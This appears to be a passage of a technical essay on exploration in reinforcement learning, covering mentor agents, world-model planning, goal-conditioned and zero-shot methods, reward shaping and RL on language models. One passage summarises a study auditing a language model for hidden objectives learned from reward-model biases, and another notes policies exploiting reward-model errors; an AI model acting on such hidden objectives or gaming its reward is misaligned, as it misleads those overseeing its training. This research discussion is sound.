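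The proof first shows that the agent must try every plan infinitely often. Suppose it tries some plan ten times and then never again, although it keeps getting the chance. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which an eleventh attempt brings the maximum reward forever. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it must try again, and the same argument applies after every later attempt. If one of the plans has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and it keeps falling towards zero with further attempts.

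The theorem assumes that no strategy in the true environment earns close to the maximum reward forever, since an agent that had found one could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues note that the known asymptotically optimal agents have the same problem without this assumption. The theorem doesn't specify how soon the destruction comes. It also concerns an agent with a single life, so it doesn't conflict with reward-free exploration. Jin and colleagues' agent starts afresh every episode, so a fatal mistake ends only one episode. The same is true of a player of *Montezuma's Revenge*, but not of a physical robot that can break.

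One response is to accept that the agent will stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable behaviour for AIXI, given their theorem. They illustrate it with a Bayesian agent that can always take a reward of 0.5 or try an action that gives nothing now but may start to give 1 at some unknown time. Trying the action once at the start raises the agent's expected reward from 0.50 to 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt is worth at most 0.46, so the agent takes the 0.5 instead.

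They propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, possibly a human. Mentee hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. They prove that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that it asks for help less and less. The method's safety depends on the mentor avoiding disasters.

Relying on a mentor can also limit how far a designer can steer the agent. Cohen and colleagues describe a related agent by Kosoy for environments with finitely many states. The agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. If the mentor never picks up the sword, this agent won't either, no matter how much reward the sword would bring.

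## Ways to reach a state without having visited it in training

Exploring enough for any reward takes a lot of training, and it is dangerous for an agent that can break or die. Designers have other options, because the bound on what a change of reward can do rests on assumptions about training. It assumes that the agent learns about a reward only by visiting the states that carry it, and that the reward affects the agent only during training. It also treats the hitting probability h as fixed, but a designer can raise h by changing where the agent starts or what else it earns reward for.

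### Generalising to new states

A policy also chooses actions in states it never visited in training. An agent that has learned to climb ladders and jump over skulls in one room of *Montezuma's Revenge* may do the same in a room it has never seen, and may find a sword there. The sword's weight in the reward function had no effect on training, so the designer can't use it to encourage or prevent this behaviour.

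How far a policy generalises depends heavily on the training method. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on recordings of a dot moving around two rooms joined by a door. One dataset covered both rooms, but each recording stayed inside a single room, so the data never showed the dot going from one to the other. In the test, the agent had to start in one room and reach a point in the other.

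| Method | Success with good data | Success with no door crossings in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Four goal-conditioned methods | 86–96% | 8–26% |
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| PLDM | 80% | 34% |

The four goal-conditioned methods, which take a goal as an input, learned from pairs of states and goals taken from the same recording, so they never practised with a goal in the other room. HILP learns an internal map in which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them, and a policy that can move in any direction on that map. Sobal and colleagues suggest that the map's structure let HILP connect the two rooms.

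The goals in this test appeared in the training data, and only the crossing was new. In a harder test, the agents trained on random movement in 5 to 40 mazes and then had to navigate mazes with different walls. Every method succeeded 100% of the time when trained and tested on a single fixed maze. In the new mazes, only PLDM succeeded reliably, and it did so even after training on just five layouts.

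### Planning with a known reward

PLDM stands for "planning with a latent dynamics model". It never learns a policy. It learns to predict what each action will do, and chooses its actions by searching through those predictions:

1. One neural network turns the current screen and the goal screen into lists of numbers.
2. A second network predicts how the first list would change under many possible sequences of actions.
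3. Each sequence gets a cost, which is the sum of the distances between its predicted states and the goal.
4. The agent takes the first action of the cheapest sequence, looks at the new screen and plans again.

The goal affects only the third step, so a designer can change the goal without retraining the agent. Sobal and colleagues reversed the sign of the cost, which made the agent move away from the specified state. They used this to make it run from a pursuer, a task it had never trained on, and it escaped more often than HILP did.

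A planner can work out the reward in a state without visiting it. If it has the formula for the four item weights, it can calculate that a screen showing a sword is worth 1,000 points before it has seen one. It still needs a sequence of actions that it predicts will lead to that screen. If its model was trained only on the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, it has no information about where the sword is or what lies behind the door, so knowing the sword's value doesn't help it get there.

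Predictions also become less reliable away from the training data, and a planner is likely to choose plans that depend on the errors. Suppose it compares a familiar plan, which it correctly predicts to be worth 2, with 1,000 unfamiliar plans that are really worth 0. If its predictions for the unfamiliar plans have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of them will be about 3.2 on average, so the planner will usually pick an unfamiliar plan and get nothing.

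*Search or Scoring?* (2026) lists this among the known reasons why planning with learned models fails. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how it happens in models trained on expert recordings. The planner searches for actions that improve its objective, whether or not an expert would take them, so it often reaches states that were rare or absent in the model's training data. Small errors then add up as the model predicts further ahead. The paper's remedy is to try out the planner's proposed actions, correct the predictions and train the model on the results, which amounts to exploring the states that planning leads to.

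Another remedy is to keep the planner close to the data. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) trains a model whose planner chooses among short learned skills. It proves that the model's average error on the planner's first proposals is at most its error on the training skills plus a penalty that grows with the difference between the proposed skills and the training skills. The guarantee doesn't directly cover proposals the planner has refined. A planner restricted this way is also less able to aim for something new.

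*stable-worldmodel* (2026) tested planning after changes to features such as the colour, shape and size of objects, and most models succeeded much less often even when the changes were mild. A model's prediction error was a poor guide to whether its plan would work, so a designer may not be able to tell from the average error which new goals are safe to set.

### Giving the agent an unvisited goal

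A designer who knows what the desired outcome looks like can show it to the agent before training starts. In *A Single Goal Is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2025) gave an agent one observation of a goal state and no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals. They expected this to work badly, because until the agent reaches the goal, it has no real information about how to get there.

Their method modifies an existing algorithm called contrastive reinforcement learning. One network turns a state s and an action a into a list of numbers φ(s, a), and another turns a possible future state g into a list ψ(g). Training makes the product φ(s, a) · ψ(g) large when g came soon after s and a in the agent's own experience, and small when g is a state from some other point in its experience. The policy learns to choose actions that make the product large for a given g. Earlier work asked the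 agent to practise on a range of goals. Liu and colleagues told it to pursue the final, hardest goal in every episode. (When they updated the policy, they still used many different states from its experience as goals.)

They tested the method on four tasks. Three used a simulated robot arm, which had to move a block from one bin to another, put a lid on a box, or insert a peg into a hole. In the fourth, a point had to travel through a spiral maze. Random actions never succeeded at any of them:

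| Task | Episodes of random play, all unsuccessful | Average episodes before the method's first success |
|---|---|---|
| Lid on box | 600,000 | 3,197 |
| Block into bin | 600,000 | 9,329 |
| Spiral maze | 400,000 | 11,724 |
| Peg into hole | 600,000 | 15,895 |

If random play put the lid on the box in 5 of every million episodes, it would have about a 5% chance of failing 600,000 times in a row, so its true success rate is probably lower. Even at 5 in a million, it would have less than a 2% chance of succeeding within 3,197 episodes.

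The agents learned to move the hand, then to push the object, and later to pick it up, all before reaching the goal for the first time. All five training runs eventually solved each robot task, but they found different solutions. One learned to flick the block out of its bin, while another lifted it gently and dropped it into the other bin. The method did much better than the same algorithm practising on a range of goals chosen by people. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, rarely reached the goal even with a detailed reward for progress.

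The agent has information about its goal from the first step, which matters for the bound because two agents with different goals can behave differently immediately. Their training can therefore differ before either has visited its goal. The agent does eventually visit the goal, and from then on it can learn from its successes.

Liu and colleagues could not explain why the method explored so well. It worked much less well when they replaced the product of two lists with a single network that took the state, action and goal together, which suggested that the lists were important. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, offer an explanation. They show that, under an assumption about how the lists line up after training, the policy is in effect maximising a hidden reward:

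ψ(s) · ψ(g)

The network scores how similar the current state is to the goal. At first, nearly all states score high. When the agent passes through some states without finding the goal, training lowers their scores, so the agent tries somewhere else. Once it finds the goal, the scores of states along the successful path start to rise, and the agent repeats the path.

They checked this by changing the lists directly. When they gave a patch of one room the same list as the goal, the agent was drawn to the patch and often detoured through it even after learning to reach the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite list, the agent avoided the room and found another route. They also reproduced the exploration in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle without neural networks. The agent needed about 100 times as much experience when they replaced the lists with a plain table of similarities, with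 one number for each pair of states.

The method isn't guaranteed to find the goal quickly. Bastankhah and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case the agent would have to search every state, although they did not see this in practice. The designer also needs an observation of the goal. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, that would be a picture of the player holding the sword, but the only instruction available might be that swords are valuable. A single picture also can't express a tradeoff, such as how many torches a sword is worth. Liu and colleagues gave the agent an impossible goal in a maze to see whether this would make it explore in general. The agent appeared to head towards the goal, got stuck, and left many states unexplored.

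### Changing the weights after training

*Zero-shot* methods let the designer change the reward without retraining the agent. They use experience without rewards to train a policy that takes a description of the reward as an input.

Successor features are one way to do this, because new weights simply put new prices on what each existing policy collects. As *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, an agent with several stored policies can then pick the action that scores highest under any of them. Suppose it has only ever explored the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* and has stored two policies. We can ignore discounting and count only the items each policy ends up with:

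| Stored policy | Key, sword, torch, amulet | Value if key = 1, sword = 1,000 | Value if key = 1, sword = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the platform | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Fetch the key | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |

Neither policy collects a sword, so the sword's weight always multiplies zero. The agent can respond immediately to a new weight on the key, but exploration still limits how it can respond to the other three weights.

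*Forward-backward representations* do not need the designer to choose the features. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, describe how they work. The method learns a list of numbers B(s) for each state s, and another list F(s, a, z) for taking action a in state s and then following policy z. It trains them so that F(s, a, z) · B(s′) indicates how much time the agent will later spend in s′, relative to how common s′ is in the data. To get a policy for a new reward r, the designer calculates

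z = average of r(s) × B(s) over a sample of states,

and the agent then takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

If the sample comes from the training data and none of its screens show a sword, changing the sword's weight does not change this average, so the agent gets the same z and behaves the same way. The designer can instead specify a goal state directly and calculate its B, even if the agent has never been there. But the network did not learn B for that state from experience, so the result depends on how well the network generalises.

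An agent can fail to reach a goal when its training data leave out some actions, even if it doesn't need those actions. Jeen and colleagues took recordings of a point moving through a maze and deleted every action that pushed it left. The remaining actions were enough to reach either of two goals, but the standard forward-backward method reached neither because it overestimated the value of the missing actions. In other tests, its predicted values rose as the datasets got smaller and worse, even though it performed poorly.

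They solved this by training the method to assign low values to actions missing from the data, for every possible reward at once. The new version reached both goals in the maze, and it did better than the standard one on small datasets and no worse on large ones. However, this is the same pessimism that Li and colleagues found could make offline agents ignore their reward labels. It helps when the data contain a good route, but it makes the agent less likely to try an unrecorded action that leads to something the designer now values.

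*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) identifies a related problem. Many methods learn their representations by predicting what a whole family of policies would do, and according to the paper, this goes wrong when those policies choose actions that are missing from the data. The paper's method learns to predict the next state instead, and it generally got better results on datasets with low coverage. In those tests, the method also included a term that keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

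*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) isolates the effect of how z is chosen. In its example, a random walk collects data in a ring-shaped area, covering some parts densely and others thinly. The standard way of calculating z gave a poor policy, even though the representation could support a better one. Choosing z to fit the states that the resulting policy would visit gave much better results.

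Even perfect coverage would not guarantee that a forward-backward representation works for every reward. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove that an exact representation needs lists of numbers at least as long as the number of combinations of state and action, which is 65,536 for a 128 by 128 grid with four actions. With shorter lists, the method's estimate of the best achievable value can always be wrong by any amount for some rewards. They also propose a simpler version that learns only about the policy that collected the data and then improves on that policy once. This version did 24% better on average across ten sets of control tasks, but because it makes only one improvement, it depends more on how the data were collected.

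An agent can get better coverage by choosing which data to collect. Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, trained several copies of F and looked for the policy whose estimated value varied most across the copies. The agent followed that policy, added the resulting experience to its data, and repeated. It learned good policies for a range of rewards from considerably less data than other exploration methods needed.

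All of these methods also have to be given the reward. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) calls this the main assumption of the zero-shot approach and notes that it leaves no room for uncertainty about the reward. If the reward is a person's reaction or the price of electricity, nobody can calculate it in advance for a list of states. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, deal with this case by having the agent explore again. At each step, their algorithm picks a z that is expected to bring either a high reward or new information about features the agent has seen little of. The agent can already move around, so it only has to find out where the reward is. Bagot and colleagues have tested the algorithm only on a 9-by-9 grid and have not yet proved how quickly it learns.

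### Describing the reward in words

A language model, like a person, can learn that something is valuable by being told. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can affect behaviour the model never practised. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training, and a biased one gives high scores for features that don't make an answer better. Marks and colleagues told a language model about a set of such biases and trained it to act on some of them. It also acted on others that it had been told about but not trained to act on.

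The description gave the model information about reward that the model had not received by trial and error, so the bound does not limit the description's effect. But suppose we run the training twice with the same descriptions and change only the reward model's actual score for a held-out bias. If training never produces an answer with that bias, both runs give the same model. The designer therefore has to change the description to steer the model's behaviour on the held-out biases.

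A false description could therefore work as well as a true one, at least until the model tried the behaviour and received a different score. The model must also be able to do what the description calls for. A game-playing agent told of a valuable sword three rooms away would still have to make the jumps on the way there.

### Starting from a demonstration

The designer can also start the agent closer to the reward, without changing the learning algorithm. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) breaks the route to the first key into five parts: climb down a ladder, go down a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb up a third ladder. The chance of getting the key by random play is the product of the chances of completing each part. If each chance were 10%, the agent would get the key about once in 100,000 attempts.

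OpenAI recorded one person playing the game and saved the states along the way. At first, the agent started each episode near the end of the recording. Once it matched or beat the person's score for the rest of the game in at least 20% of its attempts, OpenAI moved the starting point a little earlier. This continued until the agent was playing from the beginning.

In the example with five parts, an agent that starts just before the last part succeeds about once in ten attempts. Once it has learned that part, it starts one part earlier and again needs only about ten attempts to get through the new part by chance. It needs about 50 attempts to find the whole route, plus the time it takes to learn each part properly. The number of attempts grows linearly with the length of the route, whereas with random play it grows exponentially.

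The trained agent scored 74,500 points, which OpenAI reported as the best published result at the time. Its average score fell to 10,000 when the game repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, as in the later tests of Go-Explore. Some training runs failed altogether, and OpenAI could not find settings that worked throughout two other games, *Gravitar* and *Pitfall*.

Starting from saved states makes the agent more likely to reach the states along the recorded route. If the person finished with a sword, an agent starting near the end already holds it, so the reward weight on the sword affects its reward from the first episode. Training rewards the agent for its score and doesn't require it to copy the person, so it can leave the route if it finds something better. But if the torch is nowhere near the route, the agent has to find it by ordinary exploration, and changing the torch's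 reward weight may have little effect. The method requires a person who can already reach the goal and a simulator that can restore saved states.

### Adding rewards along the way

If nobody can provide a demonstration, the designer can reward progress towards the key, which is called *reward shaping*. A feature that counts how many of the five parts of the route the agent has completed would work better than a simpler feature for the player's height on the ladder. The height feature would help on the last ladder, which leads up to the key, but it would hold the agent back on the first two ladders, where it needs to go down.

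Even a sensible feature can cause problems. If the agent gets 1 point whenever it moves forward a stage and loses nothing when it goes back, it can earn 500 points in 1,000 moves by stepping back and forth between two stages, which is more than it would get for a sword with a reward weight of 100.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

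F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential is the number of stages completed and the discount factor γ is 0.99, moving from stage 2 to stage 3 earns 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 0.97, and moving back loses 3 − 0.99 × 2 = 1.02. With the second move discounted, the round trip loses 0.0398. Staying at stage 2 for two steps loses the same amount, so the agent gains nothing from going back and forth.

The same thing happens over a whole episode. When we add up the shaping rewards with their discounts, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the first and last remain:

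total shaping reward = γᵀ Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Here T is the number of moves. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every episode, the total is −Φ(s₀), which doesn't depend on what the agent does. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to every policy's value from a given starting state, so optimal policies remain optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that this is the only form of shaping reward with such a guarantee when the designer knows nothing else about the environment.

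With potential-based shaping, an optimal agent still goes wherever the item weights favour. This is an advantage over an exploration bonus, which can outweigh those weights for as long as it lasts. Shaping also gives a real learner useful feedback long before it reaches the key, which can greatly increase the chance that it gets there during training.

The guarantee covers only optimal policies, so a badly chosen potential can still lead a real learner into a dead end and keep it there throughout training. The designer also has to know roughly where the valuable items are and how to reach them. A potential that guides the agent only as far as the sword does little to help it find the torch, so changing the torch's weight in the reward may still have no effect.

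## Reinforcement learning on language models

Before any reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of human writing, which gives it far more demonstrations than one recorded game. Developers then sample answers from the model, score them, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The prompt and the text so far are the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy.

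In mathematics and programming, software can often score a model's answers by checking the final answer or running tests. Typically a correct answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0. Training on these scores is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The software could score any answer, but the model learns only from the answers it writes, just as the agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* learns only from the items it picks up.

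### Learning from groups of answers

A common algorithm for this is *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, for example eight.
2. The checker scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
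4. The algorithm makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Average score | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

If all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. (Some versions also penalise the model for moving away from the starting model, and this penalty applies whatever the scores are.)

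Suppose the model solves a certain problem once in 10,000 attempts, and training samples 1,000 groups of eight answers to it. The chance that at least one of the 8,000 answers is correct is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^8,000 ≈ 0.55.

Training finds a correct answer in 55% of runs, which is the hitting probability h for the correct answers. In the other 45%, it never finds one, so the size of the reward for solving the problem makes no difference. Among the runs that do find a correct answer, about nine in ten find only one or two. The calculation assumes that practice on other problems leaves the success rate at 1 in 10,000.

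In a small experiment, Yang (2026, *What Outcome RL Buys*) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems, including some that it almost never solved. The reward raised the model's success rate on a problem only after the model had sampled a successful attempt at it.

### Why rare successes teach slowly

Sampling more answers does not remove the whole difficulty. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that for a prompt x,

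‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 L γ(x) σ(x)^(2/3).

V(x) is the model's expected reward on the prompt x, and its gradient ∇V(x) measures how quickly that reward changes as the model's parameters change. L is the length of the output, γ(x) measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters, and σ(x) is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's possible answers. If nearly all the likely answers earn the same reward, σ(x) is close to zero and so is the gradient, even if those answers are all bad.

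V(x) is an exact average over every possible answer, so the theorem would apply even to a learner with unlimited samples. In the simplest case, a model chooses between one right answer and one wrong one. If it picks the right answer with probability p, the gradient with respect to its preference for that answer is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 1 in 2 and about 0.0001 when p is 1 in 10,000, so the push towards the right answer is about 2,500 times weaker in the second case.

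Razin and colleagues point out that the problem can arise when a designer tries to reverse a model's existing behavior. The model almost always behaves in the old way, so almost all its answers earn the same low reward. Swapping two numbers in a reward function is easy, but the model may then have very little to learn from.

In tests with the older models GPT-2 and T5, three of seven text-generation datasets had many prompts on which the reward barely varied and was well below the best possible. Reinforcement learning did little to improve the reward on these prompts. Higher learning rates, a different sampling temperature and a bonus for randomness did not solve the problem.

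A short phase of supervised training on demonstrations of good answers worked better. Supervised training raises the probability of the text it is given, whether or not the model would have written it. On some datasets, demonstrations for only 1% of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached with demonstrations for all of them.

### Accurate rewards that teach badly

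When no program can check an answer, developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer. They usually judge it by its accuracy, meaning how often it ranks two answers correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that accuracy is not enough. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

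1 / (reward variance)^(1/3),

where the variance is an average over the training prompts, measured on the starting model's answers. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises by a factor of ten.

A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still give almost the same score to everything the language model is likely to write. The gaps between scores matter a great deal for a learner that follows gradients, whereas only the ranking of the weights mattered for the optimal agent that could finish *Montezuma's Revenge* with only one item.

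Razin and colleagues tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used one high-quality reward model to stand in for people's true preferences, then made a copy that kept all its rankings but shrank the differences between scores. Training on this perfectly accurate copy raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one imperfect reward model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. With longer training, though, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward model and could fall as the language model exploited the reward model's errors.

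The best reward model also depended on the language model being trained. A reward that gives clearly different scores to one model's likely answers may give nearly equal scores to another's. We therefore can't tell from the reward alone how well it will steer training.

### Does training go beyond the starting model?

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. The usual test is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose a starting model solves each of ten problems on 10% of attempts, and training produces a model that always solves six of them and never solves the other four. With one attempt per problem, the starting model solves 10% of the problems on average and the trained model solves 60%. With 64 attempts, the starting model solves 99.9%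 on average and the trained model still solves 60%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better when k was small, but the starting models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128.

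With so many attempts, a model might reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' solutions to the hardest problems they had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The starting model had at least one valid solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result, at least on that dataset. Yue and colleagues also found that *distillation*, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, could add new ways of reasoning.

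*ProRL* (NVIDIA, 2025) is the best-known reply. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual, with several changes meant to keep the model exploring. It reported that this expanded the set of problems the model could solve, most of all where the starting model was weak.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, retested ProRL's models, and four of them had also worked on ProRL. They gave the models up to 16,384 attempts per question and recorded which questions each model solved at least once, before and after training:

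| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7 billion) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14 billion) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2 (1 billion), mathematics only | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Some of these changes are due to luck. If both versions of a model solve a question about once per full set of attempts, the question has a 23% chance of counting as gained and the same chance of counting as lost. This adds equally to both columns, so it doesn't explain why more questions were lost than gained in every row.

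ProRL's gains on a single attempt were large. On a hard graph-colouring task, the trained model was right 96% of the time and the starting model 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved every question. On three other tasks, the trained model stayed ahead even at the largest number of attempts. These are exceptions to the general pattern that the starting model catches up when given enough attempts.

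Wu and colleagues also trained the same model on the same mathematics dataset with either reinforcement learning or supervised training. On Minerva, the model scored 41% on a single attempt after reinforcement learning and 36% after supervised training. With 256 attempts, it reached 67% after supervised training but 55% after reinforcement learning, which was below the starting model's 63%. Some questions the model missed after reinforcement learning were therefore ones it could solve after supervised training on the same dataset.

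*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces such losses to problems that a model solves only occasionally. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, about two thirds of its groups of eight attempts contain no success and provide no training signal. Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing the model, and the rare successes can disappear.

### The evidence from 2026

Yang's October 2026 study covers 20 released models, including ProRL v2. He separated three ways a score can rise. The model may finish more often before it runs out of tokens, it may be right more often when it finishes, or it may solve problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. The net gain from newly solved problems was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of his four sets of physics and mathematics problems. He also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models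 had solved, and only 3.5% of them held up when he resampled or read the answers.

All 20 models had starting points that could already reason at length, so the study provides little evidence about training a weak model. The strongest recent evidence for expansion comes from a narrower task. *AuXSpec* (2026) trains a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what a program should do. With 256 attempts per problem, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 96.3% of problems and its starting model solved 85.7%. Of about 300 problems, 33 were solved only by the trained model and one only by the starting model. The gap was still narrowing, from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, but the trained model had almost no problems left to solve.

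Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Wu and colleagues note that a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small, so no answer is strictly beyond it. They write the usual training objective as

expected reward − (1/β) × (penalty for moving away from the starting model).

If q(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y, and R(y) is the reward for it, the policy that maximises this objective gives y a probability proportional to

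q(y) × e^(βR(y)).

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^β. At β = 9.2, a perfect optimiser would turn a 1-in-10,000 chance into a roughly even one. The objective therefore doesn't confine the model to what it already does well, but a real training run can't benefit from this if it never samples the correct answer.

### Putting old skills together

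Training can make an answer more likely before the model has ever produced it. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 40% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 10,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem about 35% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues in this way that reinforcement learning creates new abilities.

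In terms of the earlier bound, practice on easy problems raises the hitting probability for hard ones. If that happens, it matters little whether we say the starting model could already solve the hard problem, because a designer could reward the solution effectively only after the practice.

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that models do learn new skills through reinforcement learning, by combining ones they already have. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports a similar result in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and build expressions with unfamiliar structures. They learned expressions that divide evenly into smaller parts earlier than they learned long, lopsided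 ones, and they still had trouble with some lopsided structures.

*OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, with each skill taught separately, and then tested them on problems that needed both. The models often scored above 69% on the separate skills but failed at the combination in almost all cases. Their accuracy also stayed near zero in most settings on problems that needed a different strategy from the one they had practised.

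One experiment in *Select and Improve* (2026) may explain some of the difference. It used chains of small algebra problems where each result feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five problems when the supervised phase had included chains of two. It brought no improvement when the supervised phase had included no chains, even though the model could solve each problem separately. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. A few examples of chaining may have led the model to produce longer chains often enough for the reward to reinforce them.

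Designers can also put the combinations into the training problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems in pairs, so that the model needed the answer to the first to solve the second. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems, which were longer than any in training, from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model. These are average scores for single answers, so they don't show whether the starting models could have solved the same problems in many more attempts.

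### Rewarding the best of several tries

Another approach changes the training objective. Ordinary training maximises the average reward of a model's attempts, which favours repeating whatever has worked best so far. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) proposes an objective called ReMax, which scores a policy by the best of M tries while accounting for uncertainty about the rewards.

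They illustrate it with two actions, only one of which pays 1. The agent thinks that the first action is the one that pays with probability 75%, and the second with probability 25%. With one try, it should always choose the first action, for an expected reward of 0.75. With two tries, suppose it chooses the first action with probability p each time. The expected value of the better try is

0.75 × [1 − (1 − p)²] + 0.25 × (1 − p²).

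This peaks at 0.81 when p = 0.75, so the agent tries the less promising action a quarter of the time without any exploration bonus.

Nishimori and colleagues tested ReMax on video games. In Craftax, a large survival game, it earned 11.9% of the maximum reward. PPO, the algorithm it was based on, earned 9.3% without a bonus for randomness and about the same as ReMax with one. The ReMax agents seemed to act more randomly for longer, with no clear sign that they were planning to gather information.

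Several research groups now train language models on objectives that reward at least one success in k attempts. This could help preserve the variety that ordinary training loses. But if all k attempts fail, the best score is still zero, so the model learns no more from them than it would in ordinary training.

### Exploring during a task

So far, exploration has meant trying answers during training. A trained model can also explore while it works on a task, by searching for documents, running code or testing actions and then using the results. Its parameters don't change, and what it finds is lost at the end of the task unless something stores it.

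What the model finds may help it handle states that no training run visited. In those states, changing the prompt may steer the model even if changing the training reward would not.

The two kinds of exploration can also help each other. A model that searches well within each attempt visits more states during training, so more of the reward function can affect it.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied models that search for information. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, a model has to find out who the director is before it can search for the nationality. If each attempt allows only one search, more attempts can't make up for the missing second search. Zhai and colleagues therefore varied both the number of attempts and the number of rounds of searching in each attempt.

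They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by supervised training on expert searches. With 64 attempts of up to five rounds each, they counted how many test questions each version solved at least once:

| Test questions (100 of each) | Starting model | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 89 | 84 |
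| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what such agents can do. But on the questions with dependent searches, reinforcement learning gained only five questions and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time. The comparison with supervised training is stronger evidence, since the model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the supervised model didn't, and missed only one that the supervised model solved.

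The improvement also came mostly from using the search results better, and less from searching for different things. Reinforcement learning seems to have improved the agent's use of what it discovered during a task more than its exploration.

### Loopholes in the reward

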